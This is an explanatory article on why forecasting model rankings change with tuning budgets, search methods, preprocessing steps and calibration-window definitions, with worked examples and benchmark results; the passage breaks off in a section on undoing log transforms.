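# Why forecasting model rankings change with hyperparameter tuning, preprocessing and calibration-window choices

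## What a forecasting comparison ranks

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity from its past values, such as tomorrow's electricity price from the prices of recent years. Statisticians and econometricians developed most of the older methods, and machine-learning researchers have added many more. To find out which work best, researchers run several methods on the same data, measure how far the forecasts are from the actual values, and rank the methods by average error.

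Rankings of forecasting models often disagree. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed a field where this happened repeatedly. Researchers working on advanced statistical methods compared them only with simple machine-learning methods and found the statistical methods better, while researchers with new machine-learning methods compared them only with simple statistical methods and found the opposite. Weak comparison methods explain part of the disagreement. Another part comes from how many settings the researchers tried before the final test, how they transformed the data, and how much history they used to fit the model.

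### Origins, horizons and the test period

Every forecast has an origin, the last point in time whose data the forecaster may use, and a horizon, the number of steps ahead it predicts. With a daily series of 100 days and a one-day horizon, for example, researchers might split the series chronologically into three parts. They fit the model, meaning they estimate its parameters, on days 1 to 60 (the training set). Hyperparameters are settings that must be chosen before fitting, such as the number of layers in a neural network. To choose them, the researchers fit the model to the training set once for each candidate setting, forecast days 61 to 80 (the validation set) and keep the setting with the lowest error. They use days 81 to 100 (the test period) only to measure the accuracy of the final forecasts.

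A fixed-origin test makes all 20 test forecasts from day 80. One outlier or level shift can then let a poor model beat a more suitable one by chance (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). A rolling-origin test moves the origin forward, here by one day at a time.

| Forecast origin | Days used for fitting | Day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Day 80 | 21–80 | 81 |
| Day 81 | 22–81 | 82 |
| Day 82 | 23–82 | 83 |
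| … | … | … |
| Day 99 | 40–99 | 100 |

The forecaster in this table recalibrates, or refits the model, at every origin, using the latest 60 days as the calibration window. The forecaster could just as legitimately keep all the history, so that the window grows from 80 days to 99, or estimate the parameters once, on day 80, and use later prices only as inputs. With a horizon of three days, the last usable origin would be day 97, and 18 origins would yield 54 errors.

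Lago and colleagues run the same scheme at full size on prices from Nord Pool, the Nordic power market. They choose a neural network's hyperparameters on four years of data, training on the first 166 weeks and validating on the last 42. They then test the network on the next 104 weeks, recalibrating it every day.

### Measuring the error

Write $y_t$ for the actual value at time $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of test forecasts. The two basic measures are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

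$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}|y_t-\hat y_t| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2$$

The square root of the MSE, the RMSE, is in the same units as the data. The best forecast under MAE is the median of the possible outcomes, while the best under MSE is their mean (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*). Squaring also makes MSE more sensitive to a single large miss. Suppose model A misses by 1, 1, 1 and 5 euros over four days, while model B misses by 2.5 euros every day. A has the lower MAE (2 against 2.5), but B has the lower MSE (6.25 against 7).

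An error of 2 euros means little without some idea of how hard the series is to forecast. Two further measures therefore divide the MAE by the error of a naive forecast, which simply repeats an earlier value. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced the mean absolute scaled error, which takes the naive error from the fitting data, numbered here from 1 to $T$. The relative MAE takes it from the test period:

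$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}|y_i-y_{i-1}|} \qquad\qquad \text{rMAE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}|y_t-\hat y_t^{\,\text{naive}}|}$$

For electricity, Lago and colleagues recommend the price at the same hour a week earlier as the naive forecast in the rMAE. A model with an rMAE below 1 beats the naive forecast. MASE needs more care because its denominator is a one-step error, so a good forecast several steps ahead can score well above 1. On a single series, dividing every model's MAE by the same number doesn't change their ranking, but the MASE denominator changes between models when their fitting data differ.

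### The models that compete

Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values, with less weight on older ones, and can include separate terms for trend and seasonality. ARIMA models regress a series on its own past values and past forecast errors, usually after differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Both methods are old, run quickly and need little computing power.

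Lasso regression is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so a forecaster can give the model many inputs. The version often used in research on electricity prices, the Lasso-estimated autoregressive (LEAR) model, has 247 inputs for each hour of the day. Boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.

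A feedforward network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Lago and colleagues test one with two hidden layers that outputs all 24 of the next day's prices at once. Transformers are networks built around attention, an operation that computes how much weight each piece of the input should give to every other piece. Foundation models are large networks that developers train in advance on many datasets, so a user can forecast a new series without fitting or selecting a model. The statistician Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, regards this as the real change they bring to forecasting practice.

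### Models and procedures

A forecasting comparison ranks procedures. A procedure is everything that turns past data into a forecast, and the model is one part of it. To run a transformer on a price series, for example, researchers must first decide how to scale the prices, which hyperparameters to try and how many years to fit on. The result depends on all of these choices, even though results tables usually have one row per model and readers take them for rankings of models.

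Giacomini and White (2003) made this argument formally in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. The tests then in use compared two models' expected errors at the parameter values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. Forecasters don't have those values, so Giacomini and White used the actual estimates instead. Their approach therefore evaluates a "forecasting method", which includes the model, how it is estimated and the estimation window.

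The newer approach can give a different result from the older one. Suppose a small model is correct and a larger one adds superfluous parameters to it. With unlimited data, the extra parameters converge to zero and the two models forecast identically, so the older approach ranks them equally, however many parameters are superfluous. With only a few years of data, the estimates of the extra parameters add noise to the larger model's forecasts. For the same reason, even a correct model can forecast worse than a simpler, wrong one.

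Lago and colleagues describe two ways of using the same model to forecast the Nord Pool prices of 15 February 2017. With a 52-week window and no recalibration, the model would be estimated on data from 29 December 2015 to 26 December 2016. With a 104-week window and daily recalibration, it would be estimated on data from 18 February 2015 to 14 February 2017. The equation is the same, but the coefficients and forecasts differ.

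Preprocessing and training carry the same risk of misplaced credit. Hewamalage and colleagues object to the claim that ARIMA can handle a series whose level drifts while machine learning cannot. ARIMA's whole advantage there is differencing, and a neural network can be trained on a differenced series too. They also describe comparisons by MAE in which researchers trained their own model to minimise absolute error and every rival to minimise squared error. The winner of such a comparison may rank first because of its training loss.

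Every entry in an ordinary table of test errors comes from estimated parameters, chosen settings and a finite stretch of history, so the table doesn't show how models compare at their ideal parameter values. Giacomini and White accept that comparing models at those values is right if the aim is to learn which equation better describes the process behind the data.

### When a choice can reverse a ranking

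Let $L_A(c)$ be the test error of model A when the researchers make choice $c$, with the test period and the error measure fixed. A rank reversal between choices $c_1$ and $c_2$ occurs when

$$L_A(c_1)<L_B(c_1)\quad\text{and}\quad L_A(c_2)>L_B(c_2).$$

It is tempting to think that any choice with a large effect on accuracy can do this. It can't. Here are some invented errors, in euros per megawatt-hour:

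| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One-year window | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Four-year window | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The longer window helps a great deal, and it helps both models by 1.0, so A leads by 0.5 in either row. A choice that cut both errors by the same percentage would shrink the lead without changing its sign. Now replace the 5.5 with 4.5. The longer window is worth 2.0 to model B and still 1.0 to model A, and B wins the second row. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of the choice depends on the model. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the amounts by which moving from $c_1$ to $c_2$ lowers each model's error, B overtakes A exactly when

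$$g_B-g_A>L_B(c_1)-L_A(c_1).$$

A change in setup moves model B ahead of model A only if B gains more from it than A does, by a margin larger than A's original lead. When two models score almost alike, a small difference in gains is enough, so trying more hyperparameter configurations can reorder them.

The argument assumes that the researchers give both models the same treatment. If they don't, the ranking can change without an interaction. In the original table, model B on four years of data (5.5) beats model A on one year (6.0), although A is better in both rows.

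Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, give a measured case of each kind. They took several networks and ran each one with and without parameters specific to each individual series, on top of those that all the series share. The networks received 96 past values and forecast the next 96. These are the MSEs, on rescaled data, for a plain transformer and for Crossformer, a transformer variant that also models links between series:

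| Dataset | Series-specific parameters | Transformer | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (321 customers) | yes | 0.136 | 0.141 |
| Electricity (321 customers) | no | 0.151 | 0.146 |
| Traffic (862 road sensors) | yes | 0.417 | 0.540 |
| Traffic (862 road sensors) | no | 0.392 | 0.512 |

On the electricity data, the extra parameters lower the transformer's error by 0.015 and Crossformer's by 0.005, and the transformer overtakes Crossformer. On the traffic data, they raise the transformer's error by 0.025 and Crossformer's by 0.028, so the transformer's lead stays at about 0.12. The gaps on the electricity data are small. Each figure is a mean of three training runs, and Crossformer's 0.146 has a standard deviation of 0.003 across them, so a significance test is needed to tell whether the reversal is more than chance.

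Treating the models unequally distorts the comparison more than the interaction does. On electricity, either Crossformer or the transformer wins by 0.010 if it alone gets series-specific parameters. Moretti and colleagues warn that published comparisons commonly mix models with and without these parameters. Often the paper doesn't mention the parameters, and a reader can find them only in the code.

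### Four meanings of "window" and "calibration"

Forecasters use these two words for four different things, and one study of German electricity prices contains all four. In a day-ahead market, buyers and sellers submit bids on one day for every hour of the next, and an auction sets the 24 prices together. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) forecasts German day-ahead prices for 2019 and 2020 with a feedforward network that outputs a probability distribution for each hour.

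The calibration window is the 1,456 days of data, roughly four years, used to estimate the network's weights. It slides forward each week, when the network is refitted.

The look-back window is the stretch of recent values used to make one forecast. Here the network receives prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, along with other inputs such as fuel prices and demand forecasts. A forecaster can change the length of this window without changing the calibration window, for example by extending the look-back to a month while still fitting the model on four years of data.

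Wessel and Allen also use a window of past errors. They compare the network's forecasts from the previous 182 days with the actual prices, estimate a correction from the differences, and apply it to the next week's forecasts without changing the network's weights.

The correction is meant to improve calibration in the probability sense, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster states 90% intervals, about 90% of the actual prices should fall inside them. The uncorrected network did well by this standard overall but poorly on hours with negative prices, where its distributions exaggerated how far below zero prices would go. A correction fitted separately to the negative range cut the calibration error there from 0.0611 to 0.0051. However, the forecasts as a whole became slightly less accurate, with the average score of the full distributions rising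 from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour (lower is better). The uncorrected network therefore ranks first on accuracy but well behind on calibration for negative prices.

"Recalibration" is the most confusing term. Lago and colleagues use it to mean refitting the model on newer data, while Wessel and Allen use it to mean correcting the probabilities and call the weekly refit retraining. Foundation models show that these meanings are separate. When such a model is applied to a new series without refitting, it has no calibration window on that series, but its probabilities can still be well or badly calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler and colleagues, 2026) found five foundation models consistently better calibrated than two baseline models.

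## How tuning budgets reverse rankings

A model's tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter configurations researchers try, or the computing time they spend tuning it, before the final test. A larger budget usually lowers a model's error, but it helps some models much more than others, so it can reverse a ranking.

### How a search uses its trials

Every hyperparameter search has a search space, which lists the hyperparameters and the values each may take. In each trial, researchers fit and validate the model with one configuration from this space. Search methods differ mainly in how they pick configurations.

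Grid search tries every combination of the listed values. With three options for the number of layers and three learning rates (the size of the steps a network takes when adjusting its weights), it runs nine trials. If the number of layers hardly matters, those nine trials test only three learning rates, three times each.

Random search draws each hyperparameter value at random, so nine trials test nine different learning rates. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that random search beats grid search on most search spaces.

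Bayesian search uses the finished trials to pick the next one. A common version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), works like this:

1. Run some random trials, say 20.
2. Sort them by validation error and split them into a good group, say the best four, and the rest.
3. For each group, estimate a density, which describes how common each hyperparameter value is in that group. Call the good group's density $\ell(x)$ and the other one $g(x)$.
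4. Draw many candidates from $\ell(x)$ and run the one with the highest ratio $\ell(x)/g(x)$.
5. Add the result to the list and return to step 2.

If the best four trials all had learning rates near 0.001 and the other 16 were scattered, the next trial will probably have a learning rate near 0.001 too.

Early pruning saves time by stopping weak trials before they finish. In successive halving, researchers might train 27 configurations for one epoch (one pass through the training data), continue the best nine to three epochs, the best three to nine epochs, and the best one to 27 epochs. This takes 81 epochs in total, while training all 27 configurations to the end would take 729.

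Pruning works only if the configurations that lead early also lead at the end. *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (2018) tested this on image-classification networks. The ranking of configurations stayed fairly stable when training lasted three times as long, with a correlation of about 0.87, but the ranking at 400 seconds had almost no relation to the ranking at three hours. Pruning can remove a model's best configurations if they learn slowly, and the model then ranks lower than it would have after full training.

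The search method also affects how well a model is tuned. *TRACE-CASH* (2026) compared seven methods on 41 forecasting tasks, with 200 trials each, and ranked them by the test error of the best configuration each had found so far. During the first 75 trials, TPE had an average rank of 3.69 (lower is better), against 4.15 for both random search and SMAC3, another Bayesian method. Over the remaining trials, SMAC3 averaged 3.44, TPE 3.91 and random search 4.81. Two models given 200 trials each have therefore not been tuned equally if one team used random search and the other SMAC3.

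### The expected best of n trials

Suppose researchers tune a model by random search, and the errors of its trials are roughly normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The error of trial $i$ is then $m+sZ_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable, and the best of $n$ trials has the error

$$m+s\,\min(Z_1,\dots,Z_n).$$

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the minimum of $n$ draws is on average as far below zero as the maximum is above it. Write $e(n)$ for the expected maximum. All $n$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and therefore

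$$\text{E}[\text{best of } n]=m-s\,e(n),\qquad e(n)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

The tuning budget enters only through $e(n)$, and the gain from it is proportional to $s$. A model that is sensitive to its hyperparameters has a large $s$, so it gains more from tuning than a robust model does.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A has a mean error of 0.400 and a spread of 0.005, and model B has a mean error of 0.420 and a spread of 0.020.

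| Trials per model | $e(n)$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4200 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.3949 | 0.3994 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.3937 | 0.3947 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.3932 | 0.3930 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.3923 | 0.3892 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.3892 | 0.3768 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.3863 | 0.3651 |

B overtakes A once $e(n)$ exceeds the difference in means divided by the difference in spreads. Here that ratio is 0.020/0.015 = 1.33, which $e(n)$ first exceeds at seven trials. A team that tries five configurations of each model will usually find A better, and a team that tries 40 will usually find B better, even though neither has made a mistake.

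These are averages over many searches. With seven trials, B's best error has a standard deviation of about 0.0125 across searches, far more than the gap between the models, so either model could easily have the lower error in a single pair of searches. Lago and colleagues repeated the whole search several times for their electricity-price networks.

The winner can also change when the tuning budget is measured in hours instead of trials. Suppose one trial of B takes as long as ten trials of A. In the time A needs for 40 trials, B completes four, and A wins by 0.3892 to 0.3994.

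Dodge and colleagues measured such a reversal in text classification. They ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression and for a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a sentence, on a task with five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy when the budget was fewer than 10 trials, and the network did when it was larger. In a second experiment, they compared three ways of feeding words into a classifier. The simplest came first below about two hours of computing, a pretrained language model with frozen weights came first between about six hours and a day, and the same model with further training came first at 10 days.

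### Where the formula fails

Trial errors usually aren't normally distributed. Many configurations of a network give similar errors, and a few, often with too high a learning rate, give much larger ones. For example, if five trials have errors of 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 and 0.60, their mean is 0.446 and their standard deviation is 0.087, so the formula puts the expected best of five at 0.344, well below the lowest error the model achieved. The one bad trial increased the standard deviation, and because the formula assumes errors are symmetric around the mean, a larger standard deviation lowers its estimate of the best error.

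Dodge and colleagues avoid this by using the observed results directly. Sort the errors of $N$ random trials from smallest to largest as $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(N)}$. For errors, their estimate of the expected best of $n$ becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_{(k)}\left[\left(\frac{N-k+1}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{N-k}{N}\right)^{n}\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that $x_{(k)}$ is the lowest of $n$ draws from the list. For the five trials above, the estimate is 0.410 for a budget of two and 0.394 for a budget of five. The method needs no extra training runs because it reuses the $N$ results from the search. It can't estimate results beyond $N$ trials, and it assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to TPE.

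The mean and spread also depend on the search space. If a team widens the range of learning rates, both usually rise. Two studies can therefore run the same number of trials on the same model and still tune it to different degrees.

The most important limit concerns the data. Researchers choose the configuration with the lowest validation error, and a low validation error comes partly from a good configuration and partly from luck on that stretch of data. The luck doesn't carry over to the test period. Let $r$ be the share of the variance in validation errors that reflects differences persisting in the test period. If both errors are normal with the same mean, the selected configuration has an expected test error of

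$$m-r\,s\,e(n).$$

If $r$ is one half, tuning gains half as much on the test data as on the validation data. In the example, B would then need an $e(n)$ of 2.67 to overtake A, and the crossing would move from seven trials to between 100 and 200. B would still lead on the validation data from the seventh trial.

*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) gives an extreme case. It tested ways of choosing among several candidate forecasts from Chronos-Bolt-small, a foundation model. On ETTh1, a set of hourly electricity data, choosing the better of two candidates using the test data cut the MSE by 1.3%, while choosing by validation error gave a result 0.1% worse than the unmodified model.

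### Five models after equal tuning

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tuned eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks in the process. They found that slight changes to the setup or the error measure can change which model looks best. An earlier version, *Position: There Are No Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (February 2025), compared five models using more than 3,500 trained networks and gives detailed results.

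DLinear is the simplest of the five models. It splits the recent past into a trend and a remainder and forecasts each with one linear layer. Zeng, Chen and colleagues used it in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* to question whether transformers were worth their complexity. PatchTST is a transformer that cuts each series into short segments, iTransformer applies attention across series, and TimeXer is a transformer that can use external variables. TimeMixer combines the series at several time scales.

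Each search ran 40 trials using TPE with successive halving. The researchers searched four look-back windows (96 to 720 steps), four learning rates, up to four layer counts and up to six network widths. The full space has 384 combinations, so 40 trials cover about a tenth of it. TimeMixer had a smaller space of 192 because larger versions needed too much memory. DLinear has no layers or widths to vary, which leaves 16 combinations, and 40 trials can cover them all. The same budget therefore brought DLinear closer to its best possible result than it brought the transformers to theirs.

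They then trained each tuned model three times and forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead. This table gives each model's MSE on rescaled data, averaged over horizons and datasets, and its average rank by MSE (1 is best, and five equal models would each average 3). The middle column leaves out MotorImagery, one of the health datasets.

| Model | MSE, 14 datasets | MSE, 13 datasets | Average rank, 14 datasets |
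|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.505 | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.505 | 2.93 |
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 0.483 | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2,593 | 3.00 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.486 | 2.93 |

One setting largely determines TimeMixer's average. On exchange rates at a horizon of 336, its MSE averaged 134,815 over three training runs but was only 1.58 in the best run. All three runs used the same hyperparameters, so a team that trained only once could have ranked TimeMixer anywhere from competitive to last.

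iTransformer has the lowest average MSE, but almost all of its lead comes from MotorImagery, where errors are so large that they dominate the average. Its MSE there is 1.69, while the other models' are between 3.6 and 4.6. Without MotorImagery, its lead over TimeXer shrinks from 0.142 to 0.003. If the 96-step forecasts are dropped as well, TimeXer comes first, with 0.515 against 0.517. TimeXer also comes first on the 13 datasets if each model is scored by the best of its three runs instead of their mean.

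The average ranks are even less stable. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer tie for first place, but PatchTST is alone in first without BeijingAir, iTransformer without KDDCup2018, and TimeXer without BenzeneConcentration. PatchTST and TimeXer each have the lowest MSE on three datasets and iTransformer on two, while DLinear or TimeMixer has the lowest on the other six. The differences among the models were also not statistically significant.

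The searches seem fairly reliable. When the researchers ran a second, independent search for four models on ten datasets at the 96-step horizon, most results barely changed. The exceptions were PatchTST on BeijingAir and TimeXer on BenzeneConcentration.

Original papers report much clearer wins. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a language model to forecasting, reported the best performance in 36 of 40 cases against 11 rivals. If all 12 models were equally good, one of them would be very unlikely to win 36 times by luck, so either Time-LLM was much better or the comparison favoured it. Brigato and colleagues didn't test Time-LLM, but they did test TimeMixer, which had consistently ranked first in published results. After a hyperparameter search based on published settings, TimeMixer, iTransformer and PatchTST performed about equally well.

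The clearest measurement of the effect of tuning comes from DLinear on Weather, a dataset of 21 variables recorded every ten minutes, at a horizon of 96 steps. Tuning lowered its MSE by 15%, from 0.198 with settings shared by all models to 0.168. Four earlier papers reported 0.195 or 0.196 without tuning, and three reported 0.176 with it.

DLinear's gain of 0.030 from tuning is larger than the 0.022 gap between the best and worst of the five tuned models on this task, PatchTST at 0.146 and DLinear at 0.168. DLinear still ranks last after tuning, but most of its apparent deficit disappears. Part of the gain comes from changing the look-back window. The shared settings fixed it at 96 steps, and DLinear underfits with fewer than 336. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) found that changing this window alone can reverse the order of two models.

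The February 2025 version answers several possible objections, including that its results are suboptimal because the experiments were limited. It replies that it never aimed for a definitive ranking, and that if better searches would change the results, this supports its point that small changes in setup change rankings. That reply works against claims that one model is best, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good, because an architecture that needs hundreds of trials to reach its best would look average after 40.

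Another objection is that a selection of recent models leaves out influential older ones. The researchers chose recent models to examine the current state of the field, and the 2026 version raises the number of models from five to eight. A third objection is that some models are consistently best on particular datasets. The researchers accept this but argue that it doesn't make those models the best in general. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's error is less than half of any rival's even after tuning, and the researchers recommend looking for more datasets that separate models so clearly.

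### Tuned models against untuned baselines

The discussion so far assumes that every model gets the same tuning budget. In many papers, though, the researchers tune their own new model and either copy its rivals' results from earlier papers or run the rivals at default settings.

Suppose two identical copies of model B from the example are compared, one tuned with 40 trials and the other given a single random trial. The formula gives expected errors of 0.377 and 0.420, so unequal tuning alone makes the first copy look 10% better. Library defaults are usually better than a random draw, which makes the distortion smaller in practice, but they were also set without knowledge of the data at hand.

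*Actor-Enriched Time Series Forecasting of Process Performance* (2025) tests whether information about the people involved improves forecasts of how long cases take to pass through an organisation. At default settings, the models with this information often had no advantage over the baselines. The advantage appeared only after tuning, so a study that skipped tuning would have reached the wrong conclusion. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, the defaults of 100 trees and a learning rate of 0.3 were far from the best configurations, which had 1,000 to 3,000 trees and learning rates between 0.05 and 0.1.

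Scores copied from another paper depend on that laboratory's choices. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, audited the code of 16 forecasting models and found that two details, the look-back window and a bug that drops the last batch of test data, change published scores more than one might expect. If a test period has 1,000 forecasts, a program with this bug would ignore the last eight when using batches of 32 and the last 488 when using batches of 512. Two papers can therefore report scores for the same dataset that cover different stretches of time.

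Some papers leave competing models out of their comparisons. Brigato and colleagues point out that the paper that introduced TimeXer omits TimeMixer, although TimeMixer was available at the time, and that recent papers tend to leave out N-BEATS, an older network that came third or better in a major benchmark.

A single study can also openly tune some models more than others. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) automatically selects settings for its statistical models based on the data, runs linear regression and XGBoost at fixed settings, and gives transformers the settings from their original papers. Each choice is common practice, but only the statistical models have settings chosen for the study's data.

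*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) gives fewer trials to models that take more computation per trial, with 2,000 for linear models, 500 for tree ensembles and 200 for deep networks. It leaves foundation models at their defaults to keep them as off-the-shelf baselines. Because $e(n)$ grows slowly, from about 2.7 at 200 trials to 3.4 at 2,000, the larger budget yields only about a quarter more improvement for a given spread. Going from one trial to 40 yields a much larger gain, so by this measure the most unequal comparison is between a model with some tuning and a model with none.

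Tuning simple models properly can change the rankings. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that carefully tuned linear regression beats iTransformer and the foundation model Chronos Base on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for ranking foundation models. Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) tuned linear forecasters and beat transformers and other neural networks on six of eight benchmarks. They also found that series within one dataset often need different hyperparameters. Results like these show that the linear baselines in earlier comparisons were too weak, but not that linear models are best, unless the networks were tuned as thoroughly.

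Stronger baselines don't always change a benchmark's conclusions. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts that must account for planned interventions, uses simple regression models at default settings as baselines. To check whether this mattered, the researchers tried 34 variants with extra features and past values. The best raised the skill score by 7 to 9 points, which was too little to erase the other models' lead, and every conclusion stood. The researchers picked these variants on the test set, which exaggerates the gain, so choosing among the same variants without using the test set would have helped the baselines even less.

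### Reporting results by budget

Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers plot the expected best validation result against the tuning budget, instead of reporting only the result of the final search. Readers can then choose a model for the number of trials they can run, and the best choice may differ between 10 trials and 100. Dodge's team also sampled 50 papers at random from a leading 2018 language-processing conference and found that none reported everything on the team's checklist. They used the curves to estimate budgets that other papers had left out. By their estimate, one published result took about 18 days of computing on a graphics processor, and the baselines in another paper were tuned too little.

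Such curves are still useful for newer methods. *TabPack* (2026) compares models for tabular data at a range of time budgets, averaging over 17 datasets and three random seeds. *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* (Navon and Bronstein, 2022) estimates how much one more random trial should improve the result, so that researchers can decide when to stop. Even the best possible estimate has an error of about $1/k$ after $k$ trials, so it is least reliable at the small budgets where rankings change most easily.

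A curve from a small search can still mislead. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers, enough to establish which was better. They then drew 15 to 30 of these trials at random for each model, 50,000 times, and counted how often the worse model came out ahead under each of three estimators of the expected best result. The unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice most often. When the budget equals the number of trials, this estimator is the best result observed, which is the number most papers report. The 2019 estimator is slightly pessimistic, but it averages over several good trials rather than using only one, and it led to the wrong choice less often.

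## How preprocessing reverses rankings

Unlike tuning, which changes a model's settings, preprocessing changes the data the model learns from. A forecaster may rescale a price series, take its logarithm, or replace each price with its change since the day before. Such a step can help one model greatly and make another worse, so it can reverse a ranking even if the models stay the same.

A preprocessing pipeline is an ordered list of these steps. If $x$ is the past data, $p$ the pipeline and $F$ the forecasting model, the forecast is

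$$\hat y=p^{-1}(F(p(x))).$$

The forecaster transforms the past data, forecasts on the transformed scale, and applies the inverse $p^{-1}$ to return to the original units. The inverse often needs numbers from the transformation, such as the mean it subtracted. These numbers must come from the fitting data, because a mean computed over the whole series, including the test period, leaks information about the future into the forecast.

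### Scaling, power transformations and differencing

The most common kind of scaling, standardization, subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$w_t=\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Standardising prices of 40, 50 and 60 euros, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, turns them into −1, 0 and 1. A forecast of 1.5 on this scale converts back to 65 euros. Ordinary linear regression gives the same forecasts with or without scaling, because its coefficients adjust. Lasso penalises the size of the coefficients, so scaling changes its forecasts. Neural networks can depend on scaling even more, especially when one network learns from many series at once. A 10% miss on a series with values near 10,000 adds 1,000,000 to the squared error, while a 10% miss on a series near 10 adds only 1. Without scaling, the large series almost entirely determine the network's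 weights.

The Box-Cox transformation shrinks large values more than small ones. This suits series that fluctuate more when their level is high:

$$w_t=\frac{x_t^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda}\ \text{ if }\lambda\neq0,\qquad w_t=\ln x_t\ \text{ if }\lambda=0$$

With $\lambda=0$, the Box-Cox transform turns a rise from 10 to 20 and a rise from 100 to 200 into the same rise of 0.69. With $\lambda=0.5$, it turns 100 into 18 and 400 into 38. The transform works only on positive values, which rules it out for many electricity markets, where prices can fall below zero.

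The inverse hyperbolic sine, or asinh, behaves like a logarithm for large values but accepts negative ones. Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022), in *Calibration window selection based on changepoint detection for forecasting electricity prices*, apply it to a price $P$ as

$$Y=\text{asinh}\left(\frac{P-a}{b}\right),\qquad \text{asinh}(z)=\ln\left(z+\sqrt{z^2+1}\right),$$

where $a$ is the median price in the calibration window and $b$ is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the prices from $a$. If $a$ is 40 euros and $b$ is 10, a price of 50 becomes 0.88, a price of 140 becomes 3.0 and a spike of 1,040 becomes 5.3. A price of −60 becomes −3.0.

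The differencing step in ARIMA, which takes the change from the previous value, is called first differencing. Seasonal differencing takes the change from the same point in the previous season, $m$ steps earlier:

$$w_t=x_t-x_{t-1}\qquad\text{or}\qquad w_t=x_t-x_{t-m}$$

The series 100, 103, 107, 112 has first differences of 3, 4 and 5. If a model forecasts further changes of 6 and 7, adding them in turn to 112 gives forecasts of 118 and 125. For a daily series with a weekly season, the forecast change is added to the value from the same day last week, so if last Monday's value was 80, a change of +5 gives 85 for this Monday.

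First differencing greatly affects boosted trees' forecasts, because these models can't forecast much beyond the range of their training values. If a series rises by 1 at each step from 1 to 100, a tree model forecasts at most about 100 for the next step. Trained on the differenced series, it forecasts another increase of 1, which gives 101.

Differencing harms forecasts of a series that doesn't drift. If the values are independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ around a fixed level, their first differences have variance $2\sigma^2$. Seasonal and first differencing together raise it to $4\sigma^2$. Errors also accumulate when the forecaster adds the predicted changes back up, so if each predicted change is 1 too high, the forecast level is 8 too high after eight steps.

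### The order of the steps

Taking the logarithm and then the first difference of a series that grows 10% a year (100, 110, 121) gives a constant 0.095. Differencing first gives 10 and 11, whose logarithms are 2.30 and 2.40, so the growth remains. Differencing first also fails if the series falls, because a negative change has no logarithm. Standardizing before a Box-Cox transformation causes the same problem, because it makes every value below the mean negative.

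The order of transformations usually affects the result, so if two studies list the same transformations in a different order, the same model may have received quite different data. Seasonal and first differencing are an exception, because they give the same result in either order. To undo any pipeline, the forecaster inverts the steps from last to first.

### Medians, means and the error measure

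Undoing a logarithm has a side effect that can change a ranking by itself. Suppose the logarithm of tomorrow's price has a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A model that minimises squared error on the log scale forecasts $m$, and the inverse transformation turns this into $e^m$. Half of the possible prices lie above $e^m$ and half below, so it is the median price. The mean price is higher:

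$$\text{E}[y]=e^{m+s^2/2}$$

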